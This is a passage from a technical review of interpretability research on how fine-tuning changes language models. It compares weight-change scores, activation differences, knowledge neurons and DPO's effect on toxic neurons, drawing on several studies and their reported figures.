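Sun and colleagues also used component scores to merge versions of Llama 2 13B tuned for instructions, mathematics and code. At each neuron and head, the merged model gave more weight to the version with the higher score. This method had the highest average over six benchmarks in three of the four combinations. For code and instructions, it scored 37.75, compared with 34.53 for the next best method. In all three, its lead came from IFEval, which tests instruction following, and at least one rival had a higher average on the other five benchmarks. The scores therefore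 helped to preserve instruction following but gave no clear advantage elsewhere.

### Activation differences compared with weight changes

Jin and colleagues made the most direct comparison with weight changes. They ran a mathematical Qwen2.5 7B model and a general instruction-tuned one on the same texts and computed, for each channel i,

D(i) = (1/T) Σₜ |aᵢₜ(math model) − aᵢₜ(general model)|

where aᵢₜ is the channel's output at token t and T is the number of answer tokens. They used 1,500 examples for each combination of language and subject. For each combination, they compared the 1 percent of channels with the largest D(i), 17,505 in all, with the 1 percent whose weights differed most by L2 norm.

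| Texts | Channels on both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| English math | 816 | 4.66% |
| English science | 936 | 5.35% |
| Arabic math | 983 | 5.62% |
| Arabic science | 670 | 3.83% |

Two random lists would share about 175 channels, or 1 percent of each list. The measured overlap is four to six times that, but about 95 percent of the channels on each list do not appear on the other.

Jin and colleagues suggest that activation differences identify weights that matter for an ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained well. The overlap alone doesn't support such a specific conclusion.

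Changes in earlier layers alter the input to later ones, so a channel can have a large activation difference even if its own weights are identical in both models, as head H did in the imaginary network. Jin and colleagues found that no single layer dominated the list, although the extremes were somewhat larger in deeper layers, which receive changes from more of the layers before them.

One could remove the part inherited from earlier layers by giving both versions of the row the same input x and measuring |Δw · x|, where Δw is the change in the row's weights. If the resulting list overlapped much more with the list of weight changes, earlier layers would explain most of the disagreement. If it didn't, the largest weight changes would more likely have little effect when the model processes these texts.

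The absolute difference also favors channels with large outputs. A channel that rises 1 percent, from 1,000 to 1,010, has a difference of 10, while one that doubles from 1 to 2 has a difference of only 1. Most channels had an average difference below 4.5, while the largest differences reached about 1,000, so unusually active channels may fill much of the list.

The weight ranking may have the row-length problem described earlier. If every weight in Qwen2.5 7B changed by the same amount, the change in a down row would have about 2.3 times the L2 norm of the change in a gate row. The model has roughly 100,000 down rows, almost six times as many as fit in the top 1 percent. Unless the ranking corrects for length, some rows may rank high partly because they are long.

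The result might differ for a base model and a lightly tuned version of it, because the two models compared here are siblings. Both were tuned, and the mathematical one also had extensive further pre-training. This doesn't by itself explain why the two rankings disagree, since both use the same pair of models.

### Is 5 percent overlap low?

Two related measures can look almost unrelated when only their top 1 percent lists are compared. If two scores are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, those lists share only about 13 percent of their entries. Under the same assumption, an overlap between 3.8 and 5.6 percent corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. That is a stronger relationship than the overlap suggests, but still much too weak to predict individual channels.

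It also helps to know how consistently a single method picks the same neurons. When Xu and colleagues chose neurons for the same translation task from two sets of examples, 63 percent were the same at the smallest size. Exact and estimated weight patching shared only about half of their top neurons in the 13B model. An overlap of 50 percent between two different methods could therefore be close to the best one can expect, but noise is unlikely to be the only reason for an overlap as low as 5 percent.

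The activation lists also appear to depend more on the language of the text than on its subject. Jin and colleagues found that the lists for English math and English science shared 67.6 percent of their channels, and those for Arabic math and Arabic science shared 80.9 percent, but the lists for math in the two languages shared only 25.3 percent. Even if activation differences found useful channels, a mismatch between the two methods wouldn't prove that weight changes fail to locate mathematics.

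Jin and colleagues then tested whether the selected channels can transfer an ability. They chose channels with large activation differences on science texts in nine languages and moved the mathematical model's weights in those channels part of the way toward the general model's, changing 4.73 percent of the weights. The average science score rose from 12.3 to 16.0 percent, while the math score fell from 88.2 to 87.4 percent. TIES, which selects the largest weight differences, scored 13.0 percent in science and 88.4 percent in math.

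The activation-based selection therefore recovered more of the lost score than selection by size. But the science questions come from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which random answers would score about 25 percent, and the general model scored only 25.5 percent. The transfer may have helped the mathematical model give usable answers more often without restoring any scientific knowledge. When the researchers merged three models based on Llama 2 13B, the activation-based method averaged 41.8 percent, almost the same as the 41.6 percent for task arithmetic, which involves no selection.

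### Predicting which weights will matter

Some researchers look for important weights before fine-tuning so that they can train only those. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that this goes wrong when the task is new to the model. The base model can't yet do the task, so measuring which weights help it do so reveals little about which ones it will use after training. Chen, Zhu and Wang use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results don't apply directly to the neurons discussed here.

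Their method starts with attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching. It multiplies the difference between an activation on a normal text and on an altered one by the gradient of the output measure. To predict this importance after training, they first run a small trial, with 1 percent of the data, one pass through it and 1 percent of the usual learning rate. If θ stands for the base weights and δ for the changes in the trial, the predicted importance is

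I(final) ≈ I(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + Kδ)] · Kδ

S is the gradient of the importance with respect to the weights, and K is the number of trial-sized steps to project ahead. Because the right K isn't known, Chen and colleagues average the results for ten values.

To illustrate the formula with a single weight, suppose the importance equals the square of the weight, which starts at 1 and reaches 1.01 in the trial. With K = 100, the projected final weight is 2. The slope of the importance is 2 at the start and 4 at the end, so the prediction is 1 + ½ (2 + 4) × 1 = 4, the correct value. The starting slope alone would give 3. The method still relies on the trial changing the weights in roughly the same direction as full training.

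Chen and colleagues used several rankings to choose 20 percent of the weights in Mistral 7B, trained only those, and measured accuracy on the new tasks:

| Weights trained | Logical reasoning | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.27 | 94.03 | 15.66 |
| Random selection | 88.31 | 95.03 | 43.77 |
| Important in the base model | 87.49 | 95.52 | 55.83 |
| Important after the trial | 92.76 | 96.10 | 87.16 |
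| Predicted to be important after training | 98.51 | 96.31 | 98.79 |

(Another table in the same study gives the predicted selection 86.31 for language understanding, exactly ten points lower.)

Selecting neurons by their importance in the base model helped with arithmetic, but for logical reasoning it was no better than selecting them at random. Most of the improvement in arithmetic came from measuring importance after the trial instead of before it. Predicting further ahead added another 12 points, and its advantage over the trial ranking grew as the numbers got longer and the calculations took more steps.

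These scores are only indirect evidence about where the skill ends up, because earlier results showed that weights that work well for training need not be the ones ordinary fine-tuning uses. Full training also did unusually badly on arithmetic, even compared with random selection, which suggests the settings didn't suit it. A rival method, CircuitLoRA, reached 98.60 percent on arithmetic, almost as high as the predicted selection.

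The researchers also tested the prediction against a fully tuned model, ranking whole weight matrices by importance on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The predicted ranking came closer to the fully tuned model's when the trial was small, down to about 1 percent of the data, but became unreliable with only one or two examples. In separate analyses of how the important parts connect, they report that the predicted network resembled the tuned model's network more closely than the base or trial model's did.

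A change score avoids measuring too early because it uses the fine-tuned model's weights. If the task is new and the most-changed neurons differ from those that seem important in the base model, that difference isn't evidence against the change score.

Weight attribution is more exposed to the problem. It uses the finished model's weight changes but takes the gradient from the base model, where a neuron that training later switches on may still be off. One remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from the base weights to the tuned ones. The products of weight change and average gradient then add up exactly to the whole change in the signal:

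F(tuned) − F(base) = Σₚ Δₚ × (average of ∂F/∂wₚ along the line)

For the neuron whose gate product rose from −2 to 1, the average slope of Swish is 0.32, compared with −0.09 at the starting point, and using the average gives the correct increase of 0.97. In a full network, all the other weights also move along the line, so a neuron's share of the total includes its interactions with them and can differ from the effect of copying that neuron alone.

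## Does fine-tuning create new functions or redirect old ones?

Fine-tuning may only change when a model uses a skill it already had, so the neurons that changed most aren't necessarily where the skill is located. Suppose a base model can add numbers but usually follows a sum with more exercises instead of the answer. Fine-tuning it to answer might raise its score from 5 to 90 percent. Copying the changed weights into the base model, known as grafting, would transfer this gain, and resetting them in the tuned model would remove it, even if fine-tuning hadn't changed any of the weights that do the addition. Grafting alone therefore can't distinguish a new function from a redirected one. Researchers also need to know what the base model could already do and whether the tuned model still depends on that ability.

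### Models with known abilities

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built small models whose abilities they knew. They made some with Tracr, which converts a short program into transformer weights. One of these counted how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They trained others, with about 3 million weights each, on strings from an artificial grammar and five tasks that involved counting letters or finding their positions.

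They then fine-tuned the models to count the letter b. In some versions of the training data, the number of b's was always higher than the number of a's by a fixed amount, such as one. A model could then answer correctly without counting b at all:

answer = g(f(x))

Here f(x) is the number of a's in the string x, and g, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, adds one. This shortcut fails on strings where the correct answer is not one more than the number of a's, so the researchers could use those strings to check which method a model had learned.

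They looked for the old ability in the fine-tuned grammar models in three ways:

1. Probing: they trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each block to read off the number of a's.
2. Pruning: they used weights and gradients to find the neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of a, then set those neurons' weights to zero. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix.
3. Reverse fine-tuning: they trained the model to count a again and measured how many steps it needed.

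The probe usually recovered the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. It did worse only when the base model had rarely been trained to count b's and fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates. At the lower rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. These neurons apparently held the wrapper, while the neurons that counted a's still worked.

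Reverse fine-tuning took 100 to 1,000 steps in models that had often counted b during pre-training, and about 3,000 steps in models that had rarely done so. A comparison model that had learned to count b first and then a needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the evidence that the ability survived is weaker in the models that had rarely counted b, which are also the ones where pruning revealed a wrapper. The probe is also limited because it can find information that the model no longer uses.

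Another experiment shows more directly that a tuned model can keep an ability it seems to have lost. During pre-training, three markers could introduce the counting task, and two of them were used only for counting the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b after the third marker. The model could no longer count a when the prompt contained that marker, but it still counted a perfectly with either of the other two, provided that counting b had been common enough in pre-training.

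Jain and colleagues also tested a model with 91 million weights that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again. In the strictest version, the fine-tuning data included prompts that asked for a twist followed by stories without one. This lowered the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as in a control model that had never seen a twist in pre-training. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44 or 56 percent, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31 percent for the control. After 300 steps, it was 81 or 69 percent, compared with 44 percent for the control. The control caught up by 3,000 steps. Fine-tuning had evidently left much of the ability in place. A classifier with 92 percent accuracy judged the stories, however, so small differences mean little.

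### When a new function does form

The same experiments show that fine-tuning can change the underlying computation. When pre-training had included very little counting of b, the grammar models learned to count it properly only if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut failed on some of the training examples. If the shortcut worked on every example, the models used it instead of learning to count.

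The Tracr model gives a clearer case, because its program was written to count only the letter a. It originally attended to the a's in the string, and it still did after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Its attention shifted only with a higher learning rate and training data without the shortcut. Whether training creates a new function therefore depends partly on whether an existing one already gives a low loss.

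This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a neuron's importance in the base model can be a poor predictor of its importance after training on a new task. It also limits how far the wrapper result applies. Jain and colleagues deliberately supplied a shortcut based on an old ability, and a real dataset may not offer one that works as well.

### Neurons that predict the answer before training

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for existing abilities in RoBERTa-base. They used prompt tuning, which freezes every weight in the model and trains only a few vectors placed before the input text. The model gets better at the task, but every neuron's change score is zero.

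After prompt tuning, each feed-forward neuron's average activation at the positions of the trained prompt vectors served as its threshold. An activation above the threshold counted as a vote for one label, and an activation below it counted as a vote for the other. On the SST-2 sentiment task, the best single neuron was right 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for the whole prompt-tuned model. Adding random noise to the activations of the most predictive neurons reduced accuracy much more than adding it to those of randomly chosen neurons.

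To find out whether these neurons depended on the trained vectors, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random vectors and with ordinary written prompts. They also searched a network with random weights. The accuracy of the best neurons was:

| Task | Random network | Base model, random vectors | Base model, written prompt | Base model, trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
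| IMDB (sentiment) | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |

(Tweet and MNLI have three labels, so the researchers combined the activations of more than one neuron.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the neurons most likely acquired their skills in pre-training. The results support this well for SST-2 and IMDB. For Tweet, the base model's neurons were no more predictive than a random network's until prompt tuning, and for MNLI they were only slightly better than guessing. The weights in these neurons certainly came from pre-training, but the trained vectors also affected their inputs. A predictive neuron may also just carry a signal that other parts of the network compute.

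The same neurons mattered when the researchers trained only the bias terms or small added layers. These methods also leave the neurons' input and output weights fixed, so the model has to use existing neurons. The results show that a model can often learn a task this way, but full fine-tuning might still create new functions.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a case between the two extremes. It fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their codes in a standard catalog. How quickly a model learned a pair depended strongly on whether it already weakly associated the term with the code. Where that association exists, fine-tuning may only need to strengthen it. If so, learning partly known facts might change the weights less than learning unknown ones, because it takes fewer steps in a consistent direction.

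### Toxic text and the neurons that produce it

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared weights and activations in a model that had learned to avoid toxic text. They first trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium to recognize toxic comments. The probe gave them a direction for toxicity in the residual stream. They then found feed-forward neurons whose output weights point in this direction. Several of these neurons promote insults or swear words.

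They tuned the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons' weights barely changed. The cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model. That alone would allow a relative change of up to about 14 percent, but the average difference in norm was also below 0.00001 everywhere except in the final vocabulary matrix.

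The toxic neurons had become less active because their input had changed. This is the g · Δx term in the earlier formula for a shifted gate product. GPT-2 has no gate, but the same reasoning applies to its input weights. Lee and colleagues traced the input change to many neurons in earlier layers and described it as an offset that shifts the residual stream to avoid the regions where toxic neurons activate.

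Most of these earlier neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative values instead of zero, so each one still subtracts a little of its output vector from the stream. If training moves that vector away from a desired direction, subtracting it pushes the stream in that direction. Suppose 1,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1 and each output vector moves by 0.01 against the desired direction. Each neuron then adds 0.001 in the desired direction, for a total of 1. A single neuron with an activation of 5 could do the same if its output vector moved by 0.2 in the desired direction, but only that neuron would stand out in a ranking.

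To check that the toxic neurons still worked, the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven of them by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, which shows that DPO had not removed the neurons' ability to promote toxic text. But a tenfold increase is far larger than any change DPO made, so the test doesn't show that weaker activation of the toxic neurons was the main reason toxicity fell.

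### How many neurons share the effect?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much those neurons contributed in four models. In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average values after DPO. They then did the same for four much larger groups of neurons. The toxicity scores were:

| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
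|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons account for 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. Lee and colleagues therefore found part of the mechanism, but only a small part in two of the four models.

Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose contribution to the toxic direction fell after DPO and divided them into four groups by whether their output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether their average activation was positive or negative before tuning. DPO made the neurons that point toward toxicity less active and those that point away from it more active.

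In Llama 3.1 8B, the four groups include 239,460 neurons, or 52 percent of the feed-forward total, split about evenly among them. The remaining neurons mostly pushed the model toward toxicity, so the improvement was the difference between two large, opposing effects. Changing only the four groups beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral because it left out the neurons that worked against the improvement.

The four groups succeeded partly because Yang and colleagues selected neurons whose activity had changed in the helpful direction. The experiment therefore confirms that many small effects add up, but it doesn't identify a compact mechanism. Some neurons still contributed more than others. In the three models other than Llama, most of the top contributors had actively promoted toxicity before tuning.

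In a separate experiment, tiny shifts in activations were enough to lower Llama's toxicity score to 0.241, the same as with DPO. The researchers changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons in each group by 1 percent, without altering any weights. But a measure of how well the model's text matches real Wikipedia continuations fell further, from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

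### Why a wrapper in one case and an offset in another?

Lee and colleagues suspect that the weight changes they found were spread out because DPO penalizes a model for moving too far from its original output. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, which could explain the local wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing a penalty of this kind hardly affected the share of unchanged weights, which counts against this explanation. They only counted changed weights here, so the penalty could still affect the size of the changes.

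The two findings may also conflict less than they seem. Jain and colleagues found a few neurons whose removal was enough to undo the new behavior, but the other neurons' weights may also have changed. Lee and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved, but didn't search for a small set of neurons whose removal would undo DPO. Each group could have gotten results closer to the other's by using the other's method.

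### How many neurons keep their meaning?

In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B neuron by neuron. He multiplied each neuron's up row by the model's final vocabulary matrix and noted the token with the highest probability. The top token was the same in both versions for 75.4 percent of the 458,752 neurons.

One neuron in layer 26 had "dog" as its top token both before and after instruction tuning. When Davies fixed the neuron's activation at a high value in the tuned model and asked the model about its favorite animal, the model always talked about dogs. So at least some neurons that keep their top token through instruction tuning also keep a recognizable effect.

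It is harder to say whether 75.4 percent is high or low. About 113,000 neurons have a different top token, but they don't necessarily have a new function. If "dog" and "puppy" have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. A neuron can also keep its top token while its gate or down weights change. The vocabulary matrix may also be a poor guide to neurons in lower layers, as Geva and colleagues' results suggested. Adding random noise to the base model, of the same size as the tuning changes, would show how many top tokens change by chance.

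Whole activation vectors can look even more stable than single neurons. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found a cosine similarity above 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The study then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. The similarity between these representations before and after fine-tuning was as low as 0.557, with the largest differences in deeper layers.

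A high cosine can hide a large change if all the vectors share a large component. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 100/104, or 0.96. The difference in features may therefore reflect a real change. But the features came from an autoencoder trained on the original model, and small shifts can switch them on or off, so some of the difference could be an artifact.

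### A constant shift from narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can also change the model's activations on text that has nothing to do with that topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They included models trained on false facts about baking, risky financial advice and a word-guessing game. For each of the first five token positions j, the researchers computed

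δⱼ = average over 10,000 unrelated texts of (tuned activation − base activation)

in the middle layer of the network. If fine-tuning affected only relevant inputs, this average should say little about the training data. Instead, when the researchers translated it into tokens, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 were related to the training topic at the best position. Adding a multiple of δⱼ to the activations made the models write text that resembled their training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. Without them, an agent that could question the models 50 times managed it for only 39 percent.

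Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favoring baking-related text on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the base model's value. The tuned models then did worse on their training data, so the shift was helping there. On ordinary text, removing the shift improved the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but only about as much as when they replaced its activations along other directions.

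Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the shift, even with only one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones. It also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace.

Minder and colleagues didn't trace the shift back to individual weights. In principle, a neuron that is active on nearly every token could produce it through a change in its down column, and would then have a high change score. Many neurons could also produce the shift together, as in the toxicity experiments. Either way, part of Δ in a narrowly tuned model probably reflects the topic of the training data instead of a skill. The tutoring model that memorized its training phrases may be an extreme example, since most of its squared weight change was in the vocabulary matrix.

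### Fast changes in behavior and slow drift

Whether fine-tuning redirects or destroys an old function can depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating text that used the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact. These disappeared much later, as the weights slowly drifted. The study reports similar results for natural language.

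A short run might therefore look like the wrapper experiments, while a long one eventually erases the underlying function. The drift is a problem for change scores because it keeps adding to Δ after the behavior has changed. It also gives some support to Yu and Ananiadou's idea that accumulated small changes harm old abilities, although the study doesn't show whether the drift consists of small changes in many neurons or large ones in a few.

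### What each account predicts for change scores

Redirection doesn't always mean small changes, and new functions don't always mean large ones. The experiments suggest four possibilities:

| What fine-tuning does | Expected weight changes | What a high change score would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a new function in a few neurons | Large changes in those neurons | Part of the skill |
| Adds a wrapper to an old function | Large changes in a few neurons, little in those that do the old computation | The switch or adjustment, without the ability behind it |
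| Spreads an offset over many neurons | Small changes nearly everywhere | Little, since even the top neurons do a small share of the work |
| Adds a constant shift | Changes in neurons that are active on most inputs, or small changes in many | Possibly the topic of the training data |

The first two rows predict the same kind of ranking. A researcher could distinguish them by disabling the old function in the base model before grafting. In the counting example, this would mean removing the neurons that count a, then copying in the changes from fine-tuning. A wrapper that adds one to the number of a's would no longer work, but a new mechanism for counting b would. This test is harder in real language models because researchers must first find the old function.

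None of these studies ranked neurons by change score, so the predictions remain untested. A convenient first test would be to check whether the 5 to 15 neurons that Jain and colleagues removed from the grammar models were among those that changed most.

Yu and Ananiadou's visual models probably use both new and old functions. The Llama version kept much of its visual score when the base language model was restored. Guessing accounts for some of that, but the untuned language weights may also have been able to use some of the connector's output. The habit of choosing from the listed answers, which Δ seems to have restored on ScienceQA, looks more like a wrapper than a new visual ability. Neurons that changed a lot during visual tuning could therefore be essential to the benchmark score and still contain little of the visual skill.

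## Is the neuron the right unit to score?

A change score gives each neuron one number. That number can help locate a skill only if the neuron is a meaningful part of the network and not an arbitrary slice of a matrix. There are good reasons to treat feed-forward neurons as meaningful parts, although many of them usually contribute to the same skill. The case is much weaker for attention neurons, which are units only by convention.

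### Why feed-forward neurons aren't arbitrary

In the older kind of feed-forward layer, a function sets negative values to zero. Suppose two neurons have input products of 1 and −1, which the function turns into (1, 0). Now rotate the pair of products clockwise by 45 degrees, apply the function, and rotate back. The rotated products are 0 and −1.41, which the function turns into (0, 0). Rotating back leaves (0, 0), so the layer's result is now different from the original (1, 0). Without the function, the two rotations would have canceled, and any other pair of axes would have described the layer equally well.

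The same is true of the gated layers in current models. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for coordinates that make weights easier to store in fewer bits, notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the feed-forward activations, although they can in attention. Elhage and colleagues call coordinates like these a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features (properties of the text that the model represents, such as being in French) to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

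### A few hundred neurons that control verb agreement

Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in 2021. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes their method for finding these neurons. It raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and adds up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. Dai's group traced facts such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" to between two and five neurons each. Setting those neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and hardly affected other answers. Yu and Ananiadou cite results like these, and similar ones for arithmetic, to support their hypothesis about change scores.

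Many researchers later turned from neurons to feature dictionaries, such as the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier, because they expected features to be spread over many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". There were four types of sentence, some with a second noun in between, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test the choice:

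1. Multiply the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.
2. Keep the k neurons with the highest results, which form the circuit.
3. Replace the activations of all other neurons with their averages, and measure m again.
4. Do the reverse, replacing only the circuit's activations.

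The two measures are

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(circuit removed) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 without it. The faithfulness is then 0.9 and the completeness 0.1.

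Arora and colleagues measured a feed-forward layer in two places: at the neurons' activations, just before the down matrix, and at the layer's output, just after it. The output has the same coordinates as the residual stream. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The researchers think this is because the nonlinear function acts on the activations one by one but not on the output. Each row of the down matrix sets one output coordinate. If the researchers are right, these rows, which Jin and colleagues scored as "channels", are probably worse units than the matrix's columns.

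Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than dictionary features until the researchers improved the first step by switching to RelP, a method that computes the gradient as if the model's nonlinear parts were linear for the given sentence. About 200 neurons (about 100, according to the abstract) then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as a dictionary circuit of the same size. In two Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were again far more compact than output-coordinate circuits and competitive with dictionary circuits.

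A neuron counts separately at each word in the circuits, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. But the neurons don't perform the task alone, since the test appears to leave the attention layers working normally. The sentences also follow templates, which makes the task unusually uniform.

A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 important neurons for this example. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. However, the descriptions cover only the neurons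 that the researchers selected by hand, and the researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

These results make it reasonable to look for a skill among feed-forward neurons, but they don't show that fine-tuning changes only a few of them. In the experiments on toxic text, direct preference optimization worked through small shifts in about half of Llama's neurons.

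### One neuron, two features

Superposition is the main reason to doubt that a neuron has a single job. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if few of the features occur at the same time. Take three features and two neurons. Neuron P responds to text in French and to legal citations, while neuron Q responds to legal citations and to recipes:

| Text contains | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
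| French | 1 | 0 |
| A legal citation | 1 | 1 |
| A recipe | 0 | 1 |

Later layers can tell French, recipes and legal citations apart because P − Q is 1 only for French, Q − P is 1 only for recipes, and P + Q − 1 is 1 only for citations. The scheme fails for a recipe in French, which gives (1, 1), the same as a legal citation, but this does little harm to the model if such texts are rare.

Suppose fine-tuning on legal documents makes both neurons respond more strongly to citations, with an activation of 1.5 instead of 1. Both get the same change score, although each also helps represent another feature that hasn't changed. Copying only P's new weights into the base model gives (1.5, 1) for a citation. The citation signal rises only half as much as it should, and P − Q is now 0.5, so later layers also detect some French that isn't there. The copy would transfer part of the skill and damage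 something else, even though P was involved in learning the skill.

Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which is compatible with superposition. It is also compatible with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found, since a neuron can matter a great deal for verb agreement and still have other uses.

### Do knowledge neurons hold knowledge?

Niu and colleagues applied Dai's method to grammar, mainly in BERT, an older encoder model. They looked for the neurons that make the model choose "those horses" over "that horses", and found one for singular and one for plural. The method identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93 percent of pairings with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that".

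Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "both" and "several" less likely, which suggests that it represents more than the four words used to find it. But this also made "scattered" less likely, and that word isn't plural but occurs more often with plural nouns. More importantly, suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between right and wrong forms. Editing facts in the same way has also been unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other models in which it succeeded 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time.

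They conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final output. Whether such patterns count as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but the weak effect is not, and it fits the later results on Llama. Both studies looked at agreement in number. Two neurons shifted the probabilities in one study, while about 200 controlled the outcome in the other. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that neurons may be a sound unit to score and that more of them are involved than expected.

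Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested whether the method finds the same neurons when a fact is reworded. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o rewrite each one four times, and located the neurons for all five versions in the model GPT-J. Two versions of the same fact shared only 37.3 percent of their neurons (the paper's introduction gives 27.5 percent). Methods that locate facts in whole layers or in chains of components were no more consistent.

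Their second test compared the located neurons with the same number of random ones:

| Intervention | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the activations made the right answer more likely | 85.1% of facts | 72.3% of facts |
| Setting the activations to zero made it less likely | 72.4% of facts | 82.6% of facts |

Suppressing random neurons lowered the probability of the right answer more often than suppressing the supposed knowledge neurons. These figures count only the direction of each effect, so suppressing the supposed knowledge neurons could still have had larger effects. But they show that a successful intervention proves little without a random control, which the Neuron-Fusion experiments also lacked. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also argues that it may be too rigid to assume a fact sits in a few neurons.

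Huang and colleagues then looked for neurons that belong to a type of task. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts, where one prompt asks for the answer to a sum such as 1 + 1 and the other asks for Python code for the same sum. The two prompts in a pair shared 15.6 percent of their neurons on average. The corresponding figure within one type was 7.3 percent for the sums and 8.6 percent for the code, but as defined by its formula, it counts only neurons that appear for every prompt. Finding any neurons common to a thousand prompts is notable, and the researchers take it as a sign that one can locate an ability even where one can't locate a fact. However, all the prompts of one type open with the same words, so some of the common neurons may respond to those words and have no part in the arithmetic.

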